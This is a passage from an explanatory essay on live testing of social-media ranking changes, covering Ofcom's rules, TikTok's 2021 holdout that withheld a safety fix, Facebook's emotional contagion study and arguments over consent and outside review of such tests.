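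As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites figures on its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so these figures don't show whether dispersion works. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them. Comparing how many videos on one theme similar users saw in a row, with and without dispersion, would be much more informative.

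Companies may have such evidence without publishing it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares the European risk assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. The internal documents contain data on compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults, but the European assessments largely omit it. When a public report gives no test results, readers therefore can't tell whether the company ran no test, found nothing or withheld its findings.

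### Ofcom's measure on live tests

British rules deal with live testing more specifically. Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content includes a measure on collecting safety metrics while a platform tests its recommender system. The measure applies to services that run such tests on their users and have a medium or high risk of at least two of the kinds of illegal harm the code lists.

During each test, the platform should collect measures that help it judge whether the change would make people more likely to encounter illegal content, and record the results. A platform can meet its legal duties in another way, but Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) notes that it must then record what it did and how this meets those duties.

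The measure makes it harder for a company to judge a ranking change by engagement alone. Its main limitation is that it covers only illegal content, and most hostile posts and most videos about sadness or dieting are legal. It also doesn't set a level of harm at which a test must stop.

Collecting safety metrics does not remove the bias from interference, so a platform could comply with the measure and still release a change that does far more harm than its tests showed. Keeping records would help over time, because staff could compare past test results with what happened after release and learn how much their tests usually underestimate harm.

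### "An end to product testing on children"

On 12 March 2026, Ofcom (2026) wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube with four demands. One was "an end to product testing on children". In practice, Ofcom asked the companies to confirm that they had assessed the risks of significant updates before deploying them. British law already requires companies to make these assessments, but does not require them to tell Ofcom that they have done so.

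The companies answered by the end of April, and Ofcom published its report on 21 May. Meta, Snap and YouTube committed to notifying Ofcom when they updated a risk assessment because of a significant change. Roblox said it would "endeavour" to do so, and TikTok said it would notify Ofcom "where required". In a statement the same day, Ofcom (2026) said the commitments would let it learn about new products and features before launch.

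This commitment is weaker than the slogan. Companies can include children in live tests if they assess significant changes first. They promised to tell Ofcom that an assessment exists, but not to publish test results or wait for approval. Ofcom can demand to see an assessment, but the assessment may be poor. Ofcom examined more than 100 earlier assessments and found "unacceptable issues" with many of them.

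### What happens if tests leave children out

A literal ban on testing with children would protect them during the test but could leave them less safe afterwards. Suppose 50 million of our platform's 500 million users are under 18. Suppose also that the new comment weight raises the weekly rate of severe harassment among children from 2 to 3 cases per 100,000 but does not change the rate among adults. A test on adults would show no harm at any stage, and the full release would then cause about 500 extra cases among children every week.

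Detecting this rise would take about 3.9 million children in each group, and in a single week the test would cause about 39 more children in the new-ranking group to suffer severe harassment. A smaller test would harm fewer children but would be more likely to miss the rise. Including children without analysing them separately would expose far more of them. If adults have a rate of 1 per 100,000, the average rate for all users would rise only from about 1.1 to 1.2, so the platform would need about 180 million people in each group, including 18 million children.

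Measuring more common problems, such as blocking or hostile messages, would require fewer children. The platform could also begin with adults, then invite a small group of older teenagers whose parents agree, and survey them often. A test on adults can catch faults that would affect everyone, although it can't show how children will react.

Leaving children out of a test also requires knowing which users are children. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat within a month, although these services generally have a minimum age of 13. Some may have used YouTube's supervised accounts, which are allowed. Others had presumably given a false age, so a test limited to registered adults could include them and the platform's child-safety measures could miss them. In June 2026, the British government announced restrictions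 on social media for under-16s, which could worsen this problem if children respond by claiming to be older.

### Choosing who bears the risk

Staging reduces the number of people a bad change can harm. In the earlier example of a rare harm, a 1% stage causes about 10 extra cases where a full release would cause 1,000 in the same time. But the platform decides how to choose the people who get the change first, and they rarely know they were chosen.

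Random assignment spreads the risk fairly evenly if a platform runs many tests. With 10,000 tests a year, each giving a new version to a different random 1% of users, the average person would be in about 100 treatment groups. Testing in a single country spreads the risk less evenly, because everyone there is exposed. A platform may choose a country because its market is small or mistakes there attract little attention, as critics suspected Facebook did in its Explore Feed test. Choosing randomly among suitable countries would at least prevent the platform from always picking those least able to object.

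A long holdout concentrates risk on the same people for months. The new ranking is usually the suspected source of harm, but if the change is a safety measure, the risk falls on the control group, which goes without it.

TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but in a 2021 test it kept about 10% of its American users, or 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg had obtained. According to the document, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", meaning how much people kept using the app.

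The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, reports that the boy had watched more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks. TikTok's review found themes of sadness or personal struggle in 73% of them, and about 10% broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. We cannot conclude from one person's history that the safer feed would have saved him. The test could have measured whether that feed reduced harm across millions of people, but the reports describe engagement as the test's purpose.

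Two US senators asked TikTok why its control groups included minors. New York's attorney general added the test to a lawsuit, arguing that TikTok had made these users' experience less safe by design. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed that some users keep the original version during tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. New York also alleges that TikTok gave some children safety features that did not work, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). TikTok disputes the allegations. Fake safety features would be worse than withheld ones, because a child who trusted them might not look for other help.

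The size of TikTok's control group also seems hard to justify. If the standard deviation of people's viewing time is about equal to the average, comparing a control group of 15 million with everyone else could detect a change of about 0.08% in average viewing time. A group of 150,000 could detect about 0.7%. Unless TikTok needed to measure much smaller effects, it could have left 99% fewer people without the safety change. Detecting a rare harm would require a larger group, but then the platform should measure that harm and have a stopping rule for it.

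### The case for consent and outside review

The best-known dispute over consent concerns the experiment reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. When people saw fewer positive posts, they wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect.

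The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Many people objected that nobody reads such a policy as an agreement to psychological research. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal that published the study later issued a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

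The tiny average effect doesn't settle whether the experiment was ethical, because it could still have had a serious effect on someone with depression, and it was not set up to find or help such people. If the researchers had asked for consent, these people could have declined to take part. An outside board could have asked how the researchers would recognise harm and when they would stop the experiment.

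Defenders of live testing usually reply that a platform that releases an untested change to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but learns less. In 2015, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to be more suspicious of a test than of imposing one of the versions on everyone. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied this attitude in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps and could print them on badges or on posters. Many people who accepted either policy for all patients objected to a random test of which one worked better. The researchers found this pattern repeatedly in 16 studies with 5,873 participants.

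Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disagree in *Critical Condition*. In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked a test no more than the worse of the versions being tested. This suggests that people often object to the policies a company tests rather than to random assignment itself. The results may differ because the two teams used different scenarios and different ways of comparing people's answers.

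Meyer's argument is convincing when both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. It supports testing our comment weight on a few people before applying it to 500 million. It defends TikTok's 2021 test less well, because TikTok had already decided that repeated exposure was a problem worth fixing. TikTok could still argue that it did not know whether the fix worked, and the Commission's later doubts about dispersion show that this was a fair question. But to answer it, TikTok would have had to measure harm as well as engagement.

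Asking everyone for consent would also weaken many tests. Only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw an invitation joined the 2020 election studies, and they were unusually heavy users. More importantly, consent from the treatment group does not cover the other people a ranking change affects. At the 50% stage in our example, someone who refused to take part would still see more hostile posts than before, and could avoid them only by leaving the platform.

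Outside review can cover people who have not consented to a test. In the United States, the federal rules for research on people let an ethics board waive consent under certain conditions, including that the study poses minimal risk and would be impractical without the waiver. "Minimal risk" means no more risk than people ordinarily face in daily life. This is a poor standard for a social feed, because if the ordinary feed is already harmful, an equally harmful test would meet it. The rules also mostly bind publicly funded research, so companies' own product tests generally fall outside them.

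Reviewing all of a company's 10,000 yearly tests would be impractical, and most concern matters such as wording or layout. A platform could reserve outside review for changes that might affect mental health, children or political hostility, and for any test that withholds a safety measure. It could tell users about these tests in general terms, let them opt out of direct exposure, and ask for explicit consent before showing anyone material it expects to be distressing. Reviewers would also need the power to stop a test, because a company could ignore their advice and leave users unprotected.
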